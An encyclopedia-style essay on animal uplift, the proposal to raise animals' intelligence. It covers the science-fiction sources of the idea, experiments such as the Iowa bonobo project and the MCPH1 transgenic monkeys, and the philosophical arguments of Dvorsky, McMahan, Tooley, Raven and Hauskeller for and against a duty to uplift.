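# Animal uplift: the debate over making nonhuman animals more intelligent

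## What animal uplift means, where the idea came from, and what has been tried

Animal uplift is the proposal to raise the intelligence of nonhuman animals towards or beyond the human level by changing their bodies or genes. The usual candidates are great apes, dolphins and elephants. Nobody has uplifted an animal, and no published experiment comes close. The word comes from science fiction, but most of the people who now seriously debate the idea are bioethicists, philosophers and transhumanists (advocates of using technology to take humans past their biological limits). They disagree about whether humans, if they had the means, would have a duty to uplift other species or would wrong them by doing so.

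*All Together Now* (2006), George Dvorsky's essay defending a duty to uplift animals, distinguishes two kinds of uplift. Biological uplift alters the organism itself, while cultural uplift uses teaching, tools and surroundings to increase what an animal can do without changing its biology. "Uplift" on its own means the biological kind.

Uplift is also the most radical form of animal enhancement, which covers any technical change that adds to or improves an animal's capacities. A gene edit that protected dogs from a disease would enhance them without uplifting them. Disenhancement removes a capacity so that an animal fares less badly in the conditions its keepers impose on it. The usual examples are hens bred blind to withstand life on a crowded farm and livestock that could not feel at all. Piero Gayozzo's *Animal Enhancement, Uplift or Augmentation* (2021) instead sorts these practices by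 who benefits. It counts uplift as enhancement because the animal is the main beneficiary, while disenhancement chiefly serves humans. But critics question whether uplift benefits the animal, and Gayozzo concedes that this is open to dispute when the aim is to make animals more like people. Defining the terms by what happens to the capacity is safer because it leaves the question of benefit open.

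The debate often uses two terms from moral philosophy, "moral status" and "person". Julian Koplin's *Response to the ISSCR guidelines on human–animal chimera research* (2022) explains moral status as shorthand for what we owe to different kinds of beings. In *Time to rethink the law on part-human chimeras* (2019), Koplin and Savulescu hold that moral status comes in degrees and depends on capacities such as sentience, autonomy or self-consciousness, not on species as such. A person, in this sense, is a being of any species whose capacities give it full moral status. If Koplin and Savulescu are right, uplifting an animal would change what humans owe it.

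### From Doctor Moreau to the Five Galaxies

In H. G. Wells's novel *The Island of Doctor Moreau* (1896), a scientist uses surgery and torment to turn animals into parodies of humans. His creatures recite a Law that forbids them to return to animal ways. Wells's readers worried about vivisection (operating on live animals), and the book is a horror story about where it might lead. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Uplift*, a tradition of failed, doomed or blasphemous uplift descends from Moreau. It includes Olaf Stapledon's *Sirius* (1944), in which an intelligent dog lives as a lonely outsider among unsympathetic humans.

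Other writers imagined what humans would do with animals if uplift worked. Cordwainer Smith's "underpeople" are slaves made from animals and given a more or less human form. The "superchimps" in Arthur C. Clarke's *Rendezvous with Rama* (1973) each do as much housekeeping and tool-carrying as 2.75 men. The humans in Clifford Simak's *City* (1952) have kinder motives. They operate on dogs to give them speech because they want better company and another way of looking at the universe.

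The American novelist David Brin named the practice. The earliest example of this sense in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *uplift* entry comes from his first novel, *Sundiver* (1980). Five more novels in the series followed: *Startide Rising* (1983), *The Uplift War* (1987), *Brightness Reef* (1995), *Infinity's Shore* (1996) and *Heaven's Reach* (1998). Brin thought the older stories had become a cliché. In The Portalist's *Excerpt* from a new introduction to *Startide Rising*, he complains that older writers such as Mary Shelley, Wells and Smith all assumed that humans would abuse the power and suffer for it. He wanted to know what would happen if a tolerant, liberal society tried uplift with good intentions.

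The setting he built for this is illiberal. A civilisation called the Five Galaxies has existed for billions of years, and by its own account nearly every thinking species in it was uplifted by another. A patron species chooses a promising animal and modifies its genes until it can reason and speak. The new species then owes its patron service as a client, typically for 100,000 years, during which the patron has extensive rights over its clients' lives and labour. The bond softens over the millennia, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Brin, David*. Patrons gain rank from uplifting others, and clients can later become patrons themselves, forming a chain that leads back to the vanished Progenitors, who began it. As safeguards, a patron can lose its standing for gross crimes, and other species may act as "consorts" who watch over an uplift to prevent abuse.

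Humanity is an exception because it has no known patron. Most humans believe that they evolved intelligence unaided, which makes them a "wolfling" species in galactic slang. Much of the galaxy finds this claim ridiculous or heretical, and the rival theory is that an unknown patron began uplifting humans and then abandoned them. Humanity had already uplifted chimpanzees and bottlenose dolphins before it met any alien species. This made it a patron under galactic law, and spared it from being forcibly adopted as an older species' client or exterminated as punishment for the damage it had done to Earth. Humans give their clients nearly equal civil rights. In *Startide Rising*, neo-dolphins and humans crew a starship together, which disgusts species that expect more deference from clients.

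Much of the interest of Brin's novels lies in the gap between near equality and full equality. Uplift in the novels is slow and experimental. Nobody yet knows the best genetic mix for neo-dolphins, and some dolphins with newer mixes become dangerous to their crewmates under stress. Neo-dolphins can also sink into a trance-like "Whale Dream" or beach themselves. Frightened neo-chimpanzees lose the power of speech and feel ashamed afterwards. To guide a species through this, someone has to control which of its members breed. In *The Uplift War*, the neo-chimpanzees on the colony planet Garth include an underclass with restricted breeding rights, and an invading alien army finds willing collaborators in that underclass.

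In a worse case from the same novel, an earlier, imperfectly uplifted client species reverted to its former state and left the planet Garth a ruin by hunting its large animals to extinction. The galactic powers then wiped that species out. Later, a group of gorillas chooses its own patrons in a formal ceremony. This is the closest the book comes to consent, but human renegades have already secretly begun to change the gorillas.

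### Bonobos in Iowa

Outside fiction, cultural uplift has a longer record than biological uplift. In 2005 the Great Ape Trust in Iowa brought together eight bonobos, apes closely related to chimpanzees, in a house designed for them. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the 18-room compound cost $10 million. Sue Savage-Rumbaugh, her sister Liz Pugh and William Fields moved three of the apes in to join five who had arrived shortly before. According to Dvorsky, the bonobos helped prepare meals, watched the front door by camera and decided who could come in. They had musical instruments, art supplies and television. They communicated by touching lexigrams, a set of more than 250 symbols, on a computer screen. The organisers planned to continue over several generations and hoped that language, art and music would develop.

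The apes learned a good deal. Dvorsky reports that one 25-year-old ape answered questions at about the level of a three-year-old child and made up sentences from several lexigrams. The bonobo Kanzi, who was 25 at the time, responded correctly to many spoken English commands that were new to him. It is less clear how much grammar this took. An ape who knows the words for a key and a refrigerator can often guess what to do with the objects, so the useful evidence comes from the few sentences in which swapping two nouns changes the meaning. When they produce language themselves, apes combine symbols in non-random patterns, but these are very limited compared with human speech.

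Thomas Suddendorf, an experimental psychologist in Queensland, doubted from early on that the apes would ever communicate more complex notions. In Dvorsky's summary, Suddendorf held that bonobo psychology has fixed limits: bonobos cannot consider abstract ideas such as the past or the future, they do not grasp syntax, and no one had seen them actively teach. The last point matters most for cultural uplift. If the apes don't teach, human trainers must start again with each generation, and the project produces educated individuals but no self-sustaining culture. Dvorsky accepts that the Iowa experiment has limits without biological change, but he sees the beginnings of such change in the voice synthesiser that the bonobos used to express their wishes. That seems a stretch, because the synthesiser doesn't change the ape's brain.

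Kanzi remained a research subject in Iowa until shortly before his death. The latest tests, according to Why Evolution Is True's *Chimps engage with pretend objects* (2026), concerned pretence. Observers had seen chimpanzees that had played with blocks drag imaginary strings of blocks behind them, but Bastos and colleagues thought these anecdotes could have other explanations. They ran three experiments with Kanzi, then 43, and the results suggest that he could keep track of a pretend object. Since a pretend object is a kind of abstraction, this counts against the most pessimistic reading of Suddendorf's view, though it has no bearing on syntax or teaching. Because Kanzi was the only animal tested and had spent decades among people, the results cannot show whether his upbringing created the ability or only gave researchers a way to detect it.

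### Experiments on brains and genes

If the limits Suddendorf describes lie in the brain, only changing the brain would remove them. Researchers have changed animals' brains in several ways that improved their performance on learning and memory tasks, though in each case they had another goal, usually to treat disease or explain human evolution.

In 2013 the groups of Maiken Nedergaard and Steven Goldman reported grafting human glial progenitor cells into the brains of mice. These cells mature into glia, the cells of the nervous system that are not neurons. Human astrocytes, one type of glia, differ markedly in form and function from those of rodents. The review *Recent molecular approaches to understanding astrocyte function in vivo* recounts that the researchers wanted to know whether this difference helps explain human cognition. According to Dvorsky's report for IEET, a transhumanist-leaning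 institute, the mice found their way through a maze better than ordinary mice, remembered better where objects had been, and learned more quickly to fear a tone or a place that signalled danger. The connections between their neurons also strengthened more readily with use. Mice with grafts of mouse glia showed no such gains, so the surgery itself probably doesn't explain them.

The later paper *Human PSEN1 Mutant Glia Improve Spatial Learning and Memory in Aged Mice* (2022) reports that human glial cells survived in mouse brains for at least 18 months. It links better spatial memory, especially in males, to glia with a mutation studied for its role in Alzheimer's disease. It concludes that grafts of human glia are a very complex model whose results need cautious interpretation.

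Robert Hampson, Sam Deadwyler and colleagues tested a brain implant in five rhesus monkeys, which IOP Publishing notes had trained for two years on a matching task. A monkey saw an image and selected it with a cursor. The screen then went blank for up to two minutes, and the monkey had to find the same image among two to eight. Trained animals were right 70 to 75 per cent of the time. Electrodes in two layers of the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in decisions, recorded how neurons fired when a monkey chose correctly. A mathematical model learned these patterns. When the model detected that a monkey was about to choose wrongly, the implant stimulated the same spot with the pattern for a correct choice.

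The researchers then gave the monkeys cocaine to imitate brain injury, and performance fell by 13 per cent. With the implant switched on, it rose to 10 per cent above normal while the drug was still active, according to Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Scientists Use Prosthetic Device to Restore and Improve Impaired Decision-Making Ability* (2012). The abstract of the paper, *Facilitation and restoration of cognitive function in primate prefrontal cortex* (2012), is more restrained, saying that stimulation improved performance in normal sessions and recovered it in drugged ones. Brin, in *DAVID BRIN's worlds of UPLIFT*, cites the implant as a sign that science may be catching up with his novels. But the device could only play back patterns from the monkeys' own successes at a task they already knew, so it made them more reliable at that task without teaching them anything new.

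Gene transfer is the method closest to Brin's, and the best-documented case comes from Kunming in China. In *Transgenic rhesus monkeys carrying the human MCPH1 gene copies show human-like neoteny*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2019) used a virus to insert the human version of the gene *MCPH1* into monkey embryos. People in whom this gene is defective have abnormally small brains. The monkeys' brains were no larger than normal, but they developed more slowly. Grey matter in the cortex reached its peak volume an average of 164 days late. In tissue from late in pregnancy, about 80 per cent of the cells in ordinary monkeys carried the marker for mature neurons, compared with 20 and 60 per cent in two foetuses with the human gene. Humans also mature slowly, a trait biologists call neoteny, and Shi and colleagues speculate that the delay keeps the brain open to learning for longer.

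They tested this with a matching task much like the one in the implant study. The monkeys with the human gene did better than the controls at every delay up to 32 seconds, and they responded faster. Shi and colleagues call the result preliminary, with good reason. It comes from at most five monkeys with the gene. The team produced eleven, but three were second-generation foetuses that they killed for study before birth, two more died in a premature abortion and one died at 76 days. The remaining five also differed from the controls in their birth and rearing. They were born by caesarean section about a week early, and three were twins, whereas all the controls were single births. Humans reared them, while half of the six controls in the brain-scanning work grew up with their mothers. The researchers found that rearing made no difference to brain volume, but it could still have affected memory.

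Several of the same researchers have since tried a second gene, *SRGAP2C*, a duplicate that only humans carry. *Brain developmental and cortical connectivity changes in transgenic monkeys* (Meng, Lin and colleagues, 2023) again reports effects on how the brain grows and how the cortex connects.

These experiments fall far short of uplift. The mice got better at mazes and the monkeys at matching pictures, which ordinary mice and monkeys can already do. No animal acquired language or any other ability its species lacks. Brin, in The Portalist, guesses that a few dozen genes made the decisive difference in human evolution. The Kunming researchers added human genes one at a time, and in the case of *MCPH1* they left the monkey's own version in place. Great apes would be far more natural candidates for uplift than mice or rhesus monkeys, but many countries forbid harmful experiments on them. Shi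 and colleagues chose rhesus monkeys partly because some 25 million years of separate evolution from humans eases the ethical worry.

It is harder to say how long the distance will remain. In 2021 a committee of the International Society for Stem Cell Research judged that laboratory animals with human-like cognitive traits were unlikely within five to ten years. Koplin, who rejects the society's wider approach to such animals, points out that scientists are often poor judges of how fast their own field will move. In 1901 Wilbur Wright said that powered flight was fifty years away, and he and his brother flew two years later.

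## The case for a duty to uplift animals

Advocates of uplift argue that if safe methods arrive, humans will have a duty not to keep them for themselves. Nobody thinks that humans must uplift apes now, since nobody knows how. According to VICE's *If We Can Make Animals Smarter, Should We?*, Dvorsky doesn't expect deliberate uplift within the next 50 or even 100 years, though he thinks laboratories will make cleverer animals by accident before then. He expects humans to enhance themselves first, which matters to his case because he thinks a species that enhanced only itself would be negligent and even hypocritical.

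### Dvorsky's argument from justice

Dvorsky begins by arguing that great apes are persons or close to it, because they are self-aware and show emotion, empathy and a capacity for language. When he wrote, the law seemed to be moving toward this view. New Zealand had required government approval for research on great apes since 1999, and in April 2006 Spain's Socialists announced a bill to classify apes as persons.

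He then draws on the American philosopher John Rawls's "original position", in which people choose the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They don't know their class, wealth, intelligence, strength or psychological leanings, so they can't tilt the rules in their own favour. Rawls had only humans in mind, but Dvorsky argues that if the veil hides intelligence and psychology, it should hide species too. A chimpanzee did nothing to deserve being a chimpanzee, just as a poor child did nothing to deserve poverty. People who resent their genes sometimes complain of a genetic lottery, and Dvorsky says that other animals have lost a "species lottery".

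Rawls thought that people in this position would follow a rule called maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is best. In a society, this means arranging inequalities to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Someone who didn't know their own species would obviously fear life as an ape, elephant or dolphin in an advanced human civilisation. Dvorsky treats that as the worst outcome and concludes that the parties would insure against it.

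The insurance he has in mind is uplift. Rawls's theory distributes "primary goods", the things people want whatever their other aims, such as liberties, opportunities and income. Rawls also counted intelligence as a primary good, but a natural one, which institutions influence but don't directly control. Dvorsky argues that enhancement technology would become a good for society to distribute. Rawls's principle of fair opportunity requires that everyone have a reasonable chance to acquire the skills that positions demand, and Dvorsky adds that apes lack the biology for those skills. He concludes that withholding the technology from apes, dolphins and elephants would be unjust. The most persuasive step in the argument is treating the technology as a good to distribute, since if intelligence was left out of distribution only because nobody could hand it out, uplift would remove that reason.

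Dvorsky also argues, more bluntly, that if we classify organisms by what they can do rather than by species, great apes "can be construed as disabled humans". We already accept that we should accommodate and care for disabled people. The comparison will offend many readers, and *The Ethics of Animal Enhancement* (Dvorsky 2011) repeats the argument from Rawls without it. It also fits poorly with his claim that species is a poor guide to moral worth. Healthy apes cannot talk, so an ape that cannot talk looks disabled only when compared with a human. Dvorsky could reply that the standard is a minimum level of functioning not tied to any species, but he would then have to show that an ape below this level is badly off, which is far from obvious.

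### Whether Rawls's theory leads to uplift

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls himself says that cruelty to animals is wrong, but places our duties to them outside the social contract. He describes society as a cooperative venture for mutual advantage and says that we owe equal justice to beings capable of a sense of justice and a conception of their own good. In *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice* (1996), Jeff McMahan quotes Rawls's remark that "undeserved inequalities call for redress", but notes that Rawls did not regard the distribution of natural assets as itself a matter of justice.

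Dvorsky concedes that even the most social animals cannot take part in advanced society, and that social justice for them may at first look like nonsense. He replies that technology could enable an ape to take part by uplifting it. But then the ape's claim depends on what humans could turn it into, and it is unclear why that should give it a claim now. A stronger argument is that infants and some people with severe cognitive disabilities cannot take part either. Anyone who thinks justice covers these people but not apes needs a reason that doesn't also apply to apes. This is a good argument for including apes, though inclusion might entitle them only to protection, not uplift.

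Deciding which animals to include is also hard. Dvorsky's essay includes only "sapient" nonhumans, but people who know they will be sapient already know something about their intelligence, which the veil is supposed to hide. Without that limit, they might become hens or salmon. The worst place in society would then probably belong to an animal on a crowded farm, so the people behind the veil would first demand an end to that treatment. Dvorsky has since widened his ambitions to all animals, telling VICE that "what we'll essentially do is just uplift the planet", but that makes it harder to explain why apes should come first.

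Even if we consider only apes, concern for the worst off may not favour uplift. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a protected wild ape has a life worth 6 and a successfully uplifted ape has a life worth 9. An ape whose uplift fails, leaving it clever enough to resent its captivity but unable to speak, has a life worth 2. Under maximin, which ranks options by their worst outcomes, protection is better than uplift, even if 99 uplifts in 100 succeed. Someone who cared about the average outcome would choose uplift if its chance of success were above about 57 per cent, but Dvorsky relies on maximin.

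He reaches a different answer because he compares uplift with life as an ape in a world that humans run. If an unprotected ape's life is worth 1, even a failed uplift is an improvement, though protecting the ape is better than either. The fear of being born an ape is a good reason to demand habitat and legal rights for apes, but not uplift.

An advocate can reply that Rawls's rule is for choosing lasting institutions, and that once uplift is reliable, the 2 is no longer a possible outcome and 9 is better than 6. That is a fair reply, but someone would have to make uplift reliable first, and the animals in the trials would bear the risk. Dvorsky suggests uplifting a few individuals before a whole species. This would put fewer animals at risk, but the worst outcome for each would be just as bad. His argument therefore gives some support to sharing a finished technology with apes, but very little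 to developing it on them.

Some critics accept that Rawls's theory covers animals but argue against uplift, because they think a just world lets humans be happy as humans and animals be happy as animals. Dvorsky replies that they forget Rawls's primary goods, which include basic liberties. Rawls gives each person an equal right to a full set of these liberties, and a society that shares primary goods unequally prevents some persons from living a just life. As it stands, this reply assumes that animals need such goods, which the critics deny. A dolphin in the open sea, for example, has no use for a vote. The better reply is that animals already live under human government and have no say in it. Humans make the rules for fishing and shipping, and both affect dolphins.

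### Custody, the glass ceiling and the duty to enhance

James Hughes, the executive director of IEET, bases his case on this dependence on humans. He asked VICE whether humans should help neighbouring species reach "sufficient cognition, and not be in this custodial relationship with humanity". He doesn't want to round up dolphins for uplift today. Gayozzo reports that in 2004 Hughes proposed allowing uplift only if it had no downsides for the animals, and giving uplifted animals the same citizenship as cyborgs and other enhanced people.

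Custody is a real problem for an elephant in a zoo, or an ape in a reserve whose borders humans police, because it can neither question nor dismiss its guardians. An uplifted animal could speak for itself, but uplift would require much closer custody, since someone would have to choose the parents, run the tests and raise the young. In Brin's novels, this kind of control over breeding produces an underclass. It is hard to see how a first generation could meet Hughes's own condition. Giving animals their own land and human advocates in court would also reduce human control over them, without changing the animals themselves.

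Brin describes apes and dolphins as trapped under a "glass ceiling" that limits their ability to speak, argue, invent and use tools. Humans broke through, and in remarks to the *Boston Globe* in 2013 he asked how we could then "turn around and refuse to lend a hand". This argument appeals to the generosity of the lucky and doesn't depend on Rawls's theory of justice. But a glass ceiling usually means a barrier to people who want to advance, and nothing suggests that dolphins want to argue or invent. Brin also admits that a fully empowered mind is a gift that "sometimes threatens to be a curse".

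His other argument is that civilisation would gain. On his website, Brin asks what could improve our wisdom more than widening the range of minds in "our great conversation". He calls these minds "wise partners" and mentions artificial intelligence as another way to get them. He may be right, but a benefit to the conversation gives humans a reason to want uplift rather than a duty to chimpanzees to provide it. The argument also works only if uplifted animals keep a point of view of their own, because a dolphin remade to think just like a person would not widen the range of minds.

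The simplest argument comes from the bioethicist Sarah Chan (2009), who claims in *Should we enhance animals?* that if enhancing humans can be a moral obligation, so can enhancing animals. According to Gayozzo, her definition of enhancement has three parts: a procedure increases a natural function or adds a new one, improves some aspect of the animal for human purposes, and allows the animal to fulfil its interests more fully. A procedure can meet the first two parts without meeting the third. For example, a gene that made cows give more milk might suit farmers but leave the cows lame. Only the animal's own interests can support a duty owed to the animal, so Chan's claim is plausible only if enhancement is judged by those interests.

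Chan's conditional depends on a duty to enhance humans, which Julian Savulescu defends. He argues that we have the same kind of obligation to enhance ourselves and our children as we have to treat and prevent disease. Anyone who agrees will find it hard to limit the duty to humans, since vets already treat animals for the animals' sake. But it is possible to accept Chan's conditional, reject Savulescu's premise, and conclude that we owe animals no enhancement. Even if Savulescu is right, the duty might be quite modest, because resistance to disease could serve a chimpanzee's interests better than language would.

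Campos Serena (2017), in *Equality for Animals?*, tries to close this gap between enhancement and uplift. She starts from John Stuart Mill's remark that it is better to be a dissatisfied human than a satisfied pig, and takes from it the idea that a life is more valuable when higher mental capacities open up a wider range of satisfactions. This idea explains why we may save a neighbour from a fire before a dog without simply favouring our own species. But people who use it seldom notice that it also supports uplift. If animals have worse lives because they did badly in the natural lottery, and if justice requires us to compensate those who did badly, then we should widen animals' capacities when we can. Campos Serena would accept about as much risk in doing so as we accept in preventing and treating disease.

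This is a better argument than Dvorsky's, because it needs no contract and starts from a belief that most people hold. But it depends heavily on Mill, who left the ranking of pleasures to judges who know both kinds, and no human knows what a pig's pleasures are like for the pig. Campos Serena also holds that having the higher abilities is what matters, whether or not the animal achieves what they make possible. That is hard to reconcile with a duty meant to benefit the animal. The intelligent dog in Stapledon's *Sirius* has far more possibilities than other dogs, but he is miserably lonely.

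### Tooley's kitten

In *Abortion and Infanticide* (1972), the philosopher Michael Tooley imagined a chemical that could be injected into a kitten's brain to make it grow into a cat with a brain like ours, able to think and use language. He was writing long before anyone defended a duty to uplift. Tooley says such cats would have the same right to life as adult humans. But he also says it would not be seriously wrong to leave a newborn kitten uninjected, or even to kill it instead. In his view, the possibility of turning kittens into persons doesn't make killing a kitten any worse than it is now.

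Tooley was writing about abortion, and he wanted to refute the view that a foetus has a right to life because of what it will become. He used a principle of symmetry, which holds that if the motives are the same and the action takes almost no effort, there is no moral difference between stopping a process before it has its effect and not starting it. So if we may leave a kitten uninjected, we may also neutralise the drug in a kitten that received it by accident, provided its new capacities haven't yet developed. Tooley argues that a human foetus is in the same position as that injected kitten.

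The example weakens Dvorsky's claim that social justice applies to apes because technology could enable them to take part in society. A kitten that could become a person doesn't yet have a person's moral claims, and likewise an ape that could become a citizen doesn't yet have a citizen's.

Advocates have several answers, the simplest being that Tooley was writing about the right to life. Failing to inject the kitten may be somewhat wrong even if it isn't seriously wrong, and there could be a good reason to inject the kitten even if it has no right to the injection. Tooley separates a creature's right to life from the value of its life, and grants that potential would matter if rights depended on value. Chan and Campos Serena, who argue from interests and better lives, can therefore accept his claims about kittens without giving up their own arguments.

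Dvorsky can point out that adult apes, unlike newborn kittens, may already conceive of themselves as continuing subjects of experiences, which Tooley requires for a right to life. If they do, they already have serious claims, whatever they might become. But a right to life would not by itself establish a right to uplift.

Tooley's symmetry principle can also be used in reverse, to argue for uplift. If someone is sure that it would be seriously wrong to neutralise the drug in a kitten about to become a thinking, talking cat, they must conclude that withholding the drug is just as wrong. The principle makes the two acts morally equivalent but doesn't establish whether either is wrong. It also applies only when acting takes almost no effort, which might be true of an injection but not of decades of gene editing and breeding.

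### McMahan's Superchimp

McMahan raises a more basic objection by questioning whether an ordinary ape has lost anything in the species lottery. He starts from what Derek Parfit called the Priority View, on which benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. A dog's level of well-being is low by human standards, yet the dog may be flourishing, while a normal human adult at the same level would be very badly off. McMahan therefore distinguishes a creature's level of well-being from its "fortune", meaning how well its life is going against the right standard, and he argues that claims to compensation seem to depend on fortune. People seldom pity animals for what they are, though the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart reportedly let his cat keep his favourite armchair because he pitied its misfortune in being a cat.

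Whether an animal is unfortunate depends on the standard used to judge its well-being. McMahan thinks most people favour what he calls the Species Norm Account, which compares a creature's well-being with the levels that the normal capacities of its species make possible. By that measure, a healthy chimpanzee with a decent life is not unfortunate, and Dvorsky is wrong to liken it to a disabled human.

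McMahan doesn't accept the Species Norm Account, and the case of the Superchimp, a chimpanzee with mental powers far beyond its species' norm, shows why the account is doubtful. Suppose the Superchimp has had the potential to develop a child's mind from the start of its life, and that it lives alone in a bare cage, but its life still contains slightly more good than an ordinary chimpanzee's. The account implies that the Superchimp is fortunate, which seems absurd. We should surely judge its life by what its own mind makes possible.

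The standard that McMahan proposes in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) does not help the case for uplifting ordinary apes, even though it does not compare creatures by species. As Campos Serena explains it, McMahan compares a creature with others of similar intrinsic potential, meaning the abilities it could reach without a direct change to its internal constitution. He fixes this potential at the moment the creature begins to exist, and uplift would be a direct change of this kind. By this standard, the caged Superchimp is unfortunate, but an ordinary chimpanzee in the forest is not, even if the means of uplifting it are ready in a laboratory nearby.

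Dvorsky assumes that if we treat apes and humans of similar capacities alike, apes will gain the claims that we grant to disabled people. McMahan also treats the two alike, but he rejects the main arguments that either has a special claim to compensation. He is writing only about people with very severe cognitive impairments from conception, and he knows that his conclusion will be painful to their families. Christopher Grau, in *McMahan on Speciesism and Deprivation*, thinks that McMahan's own framework leaves more room for judging deprivation by species than McMahan allows. That would soften the conclusion about humans, but it wouldn't make a healthy ape deprived.

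Campos Serena objects that the distinction between internal and external conditions is too weak to base so much on, because every ability depends on both. A child with a normal brain won't learn to speak if nobody speaks to her. Campos Serena would drop potential altogether and look at how much well-being a creature is capable of. The objection is reasonable, though there still seems to be a large difference between talking to a child and rebuilding a chimpanzee's brain.

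The other reply is to accept that low well-being counts in itself, whatever the creature. Nils Holtug, whom Campos Serena quotes, accepts this and thinks our reluctance to give animals priority may come from prejudice about species, since we find it natural to give priority to people with severe cognitive disabilities and short lives. This view leads to what Peter Vallentyne calls the "problematic conclusion", a duty to move huge resources from humans to animals. Campos Serena answers that being unwelcome doesn't make a conclusion false. But advocates of uplift who accept this conclusion should expect little of the money to reach their project for a long time, because hens and pigs are worse off than wild apes and cost much less to help.

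## The case against: paternalism, consent and the value of animal lives

Most critics of uplift agree with its advocates that apes and dolphins matter morally, but they doubt that humans can decide, for animals they cannot consult, that a more human mind would be a better one. Some also object that the research would harm many animals long before it helped any.

### The Academy report and the Raven–Dvorsky exchange

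A public argument over uplift began in July 2011, when Britain's Academy of Medical Sciences published *Animals Containing Human Material*, a report on experiments that put human cells or genes into animals. The Academy sorted these experiments into three categories. The government later accepted the categories, and the Home Office set them out in its *Guidance on the use of Human Material in Animals* (2016). Most experiments, such as giving mice human genes to model a disease, are subject only to the ordinary rules on animal research. Some need review by a national expert body, including any that add human genes or cells to non-human primates. In Britain, the Kunming experiment with *MCPH1* would fall into this group. A few should not receive a licence for now, such as transplanting so many human nerve cells into a monkey that it might begin to behave like a human.

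The Academy's reason was that a monkey that could reason or was aware of itself would have a moral status close to that of humans or great apes, and most countries already barred invasive research on great apes, according to *Regulations Proposed for Animal-Human Chimeras* (Abbott, 2011). Thomas Baldwin, a philosopher in the working group, proposed a "Great Ape Test": if modified monkeys began to acquire abilities like a chimpanzee's, researchers should hold off.

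This is a good reason not to experiment on such a monkey, but less clearly a reason not to create one. The Uehiro Centre's *Creating Non-Human People* (2011) suggests that the law could forbid the experiments and extend human rights to the animals. But the first such monkey would be created during an experiment, probably before any law protected it, so the Academy's caution seems sensible for laboratories, though it doesn't settle whether it would be wrong to uplift an animal for its own sake.

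Dvorsky suspected that the Academy cared less about animal welfare than about "ensuring human dominance on the planet", and repeated that humans have a duty to uplift. The writer Paul Graham Raven answered him in two blog posts, which he later republished on Velcro City as *Uplift ethics and transhuman hubris* (2011). Raven argues that Dvorsky's view is the more self-centred one, because it treats the human mind as a summit that every animal would want to reach if it could want such things. He hears "the voice of empire" in the supposed duty. He also doubts that humans, who still deny equal standing to one another, would grant it to apes, and expects an uplifted ape to live as a curiosity and an object of pity.

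Dvorsky replied that his motive was compassion. He compared uplift to rescuing someone from extreme poverty or from "having to survive alone in the jungle", and challenged his critics to give up their phones, shoes and education and live in the forest. Raven pointed out that colonisers have always spoken of compassion too. The challenge also fails because a modern human's misery in the forest is not evidence that an ape, whose ancestors evolved there, is miserable too.

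Raven then poses a dilemma. If apes are already persons, they have a right not to undergo a major change without their express consent. If they aren't, the advocate is assuming that the human condition is better than theirs. The first half needs more support, since children are persons and we make large decisions for them without their consent. The second half is stronger because, although the assumption could be true, an advocate has to argue for it, which Dvorsky's remark about the jungle doesn't do.

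Raven's claim that uplift would rob apes of their innocence is less convincing. As a reader of his blog objected, innocence is also a human idea projected onto apes. But his practical advice doesn't depend on that claim. He recommends repairing apes' habitats, leaving the apes alone as far as possible, and giving all humans a decent position before offering one to other species.

### Hauskeller and the ex-animal

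In *How to Become a Post-Dog* (2017), the philosopher Michael Hauskeller argues that condescension towards animals follows from transhumanism itself. Transhumanists, he says, believe that the well-being of all sentient creatures matters, and they regard the limits of biology as defects that humans can use reason to correct. On this view, if biology makes even human lives poor, animal lives must be poorer still, and animals can do nothing about it themselves. Concern for animals therefore becomes a duty to correct them. Hughes reaches this conclusion in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), where he says that we are as obliged to uplift "disabled" animal citizens as disabled human ones.

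Hauskeller thinks that by this point compassion has turned into pity. The animal supposedly needs rescuing from being an animal, so helping it means helping it to stop being one. He means this when he writes, in the English abstract of *Animals in Transhumanism*, that the transhumanist approach aims at "the destruction of the animal as an animal".

Hauskeller finds the same attitude in Brin, who says we will be lonely if we never try to create dolphin philosophers and raven poets. Part of the appeal of other animals is that we can't know what it is like to be one. In Hauskeller's view, a raven that wrote poems we could follow would no longer be a raven, and we would have replaced an unfamiliar creature with something easier to understand and control. He also cites a scene in *Sundiver* in which an uplifted chimpanzee loses his temper and attacks a human. The hero rebukes him for behaving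 like an animal, and when the chimpanzee apologises, praises him for acting like a real man.

The scene is telling, but it is fictional, and Brin doesn't mean his humans to be perfect patrons. More importantly, an argument about motives can't show that uplift would be bad for the animal, since a doctor who pities her patients can still cure them. Hauskeller's argument also applies less to someone like Chan, who asks whether a particular change serves a particular animal's interests and needn't think that animal life is defective.

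Hauskeller therefore needs to show that the animal would lose something, and he turns to Franz Kafka's story "A Report to an Academy". Hunters capture an ape and shut him in a small cage. He realizes that they would catch him again if he escaped, so he learns to drink, spit and talk like a human until people let him live among them. He has found a way out, but he says it isn't freedom. Hauskeller distinguishes freedom as self-government, which transhumanists want to extend to animals, from the freedom to live as the kind of creature one is, without pressure to become something else. He suspects that animals, like Kafka's ape, would choose self-government only when humans had left them no other escape.

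This is the best part of his case, because it concerns a good that wild apes have and that uplift could take away. An advocate can reply that few apes still enjoy it, since humans control even their reserves. But that is a reason to free apes from human control, and uplift becomes attractive only if nobody is willing to do that.

Dvorsky denies that his proposal is human-centred. He says the goal is to improve animals' health and functioning, not to turn them into humans, and that transhumanists want humans to outgrow their own limits too. He prefers the word "intellicentric". That answers the charge of favouring one species, but he still ranks creatures by intelligence, in which humans come first. Abolitionist Approach's *Only Sentience Matters* (2012), an animal-rights essay that doesn't discuss uplift, rejects any such ranking. It compares valuing animals for being like us to valuing people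 for having light skin, and holds that sentience alone gives us a duty not to use an animal as a resource.

A reader of the Uehiro Centre's blog suggested that apes with human-like minds would at least gain the protection of human rights law. Another reader replied that if only persons deserve protection, ordinary apes aren't being denied anything they are owed, and if other animals deserve it too, we can protect them as they are. Uplift might still be a practical way to win protection from people who would otherwise refuse it, but that would mean changing apes because humans won't treat them better.

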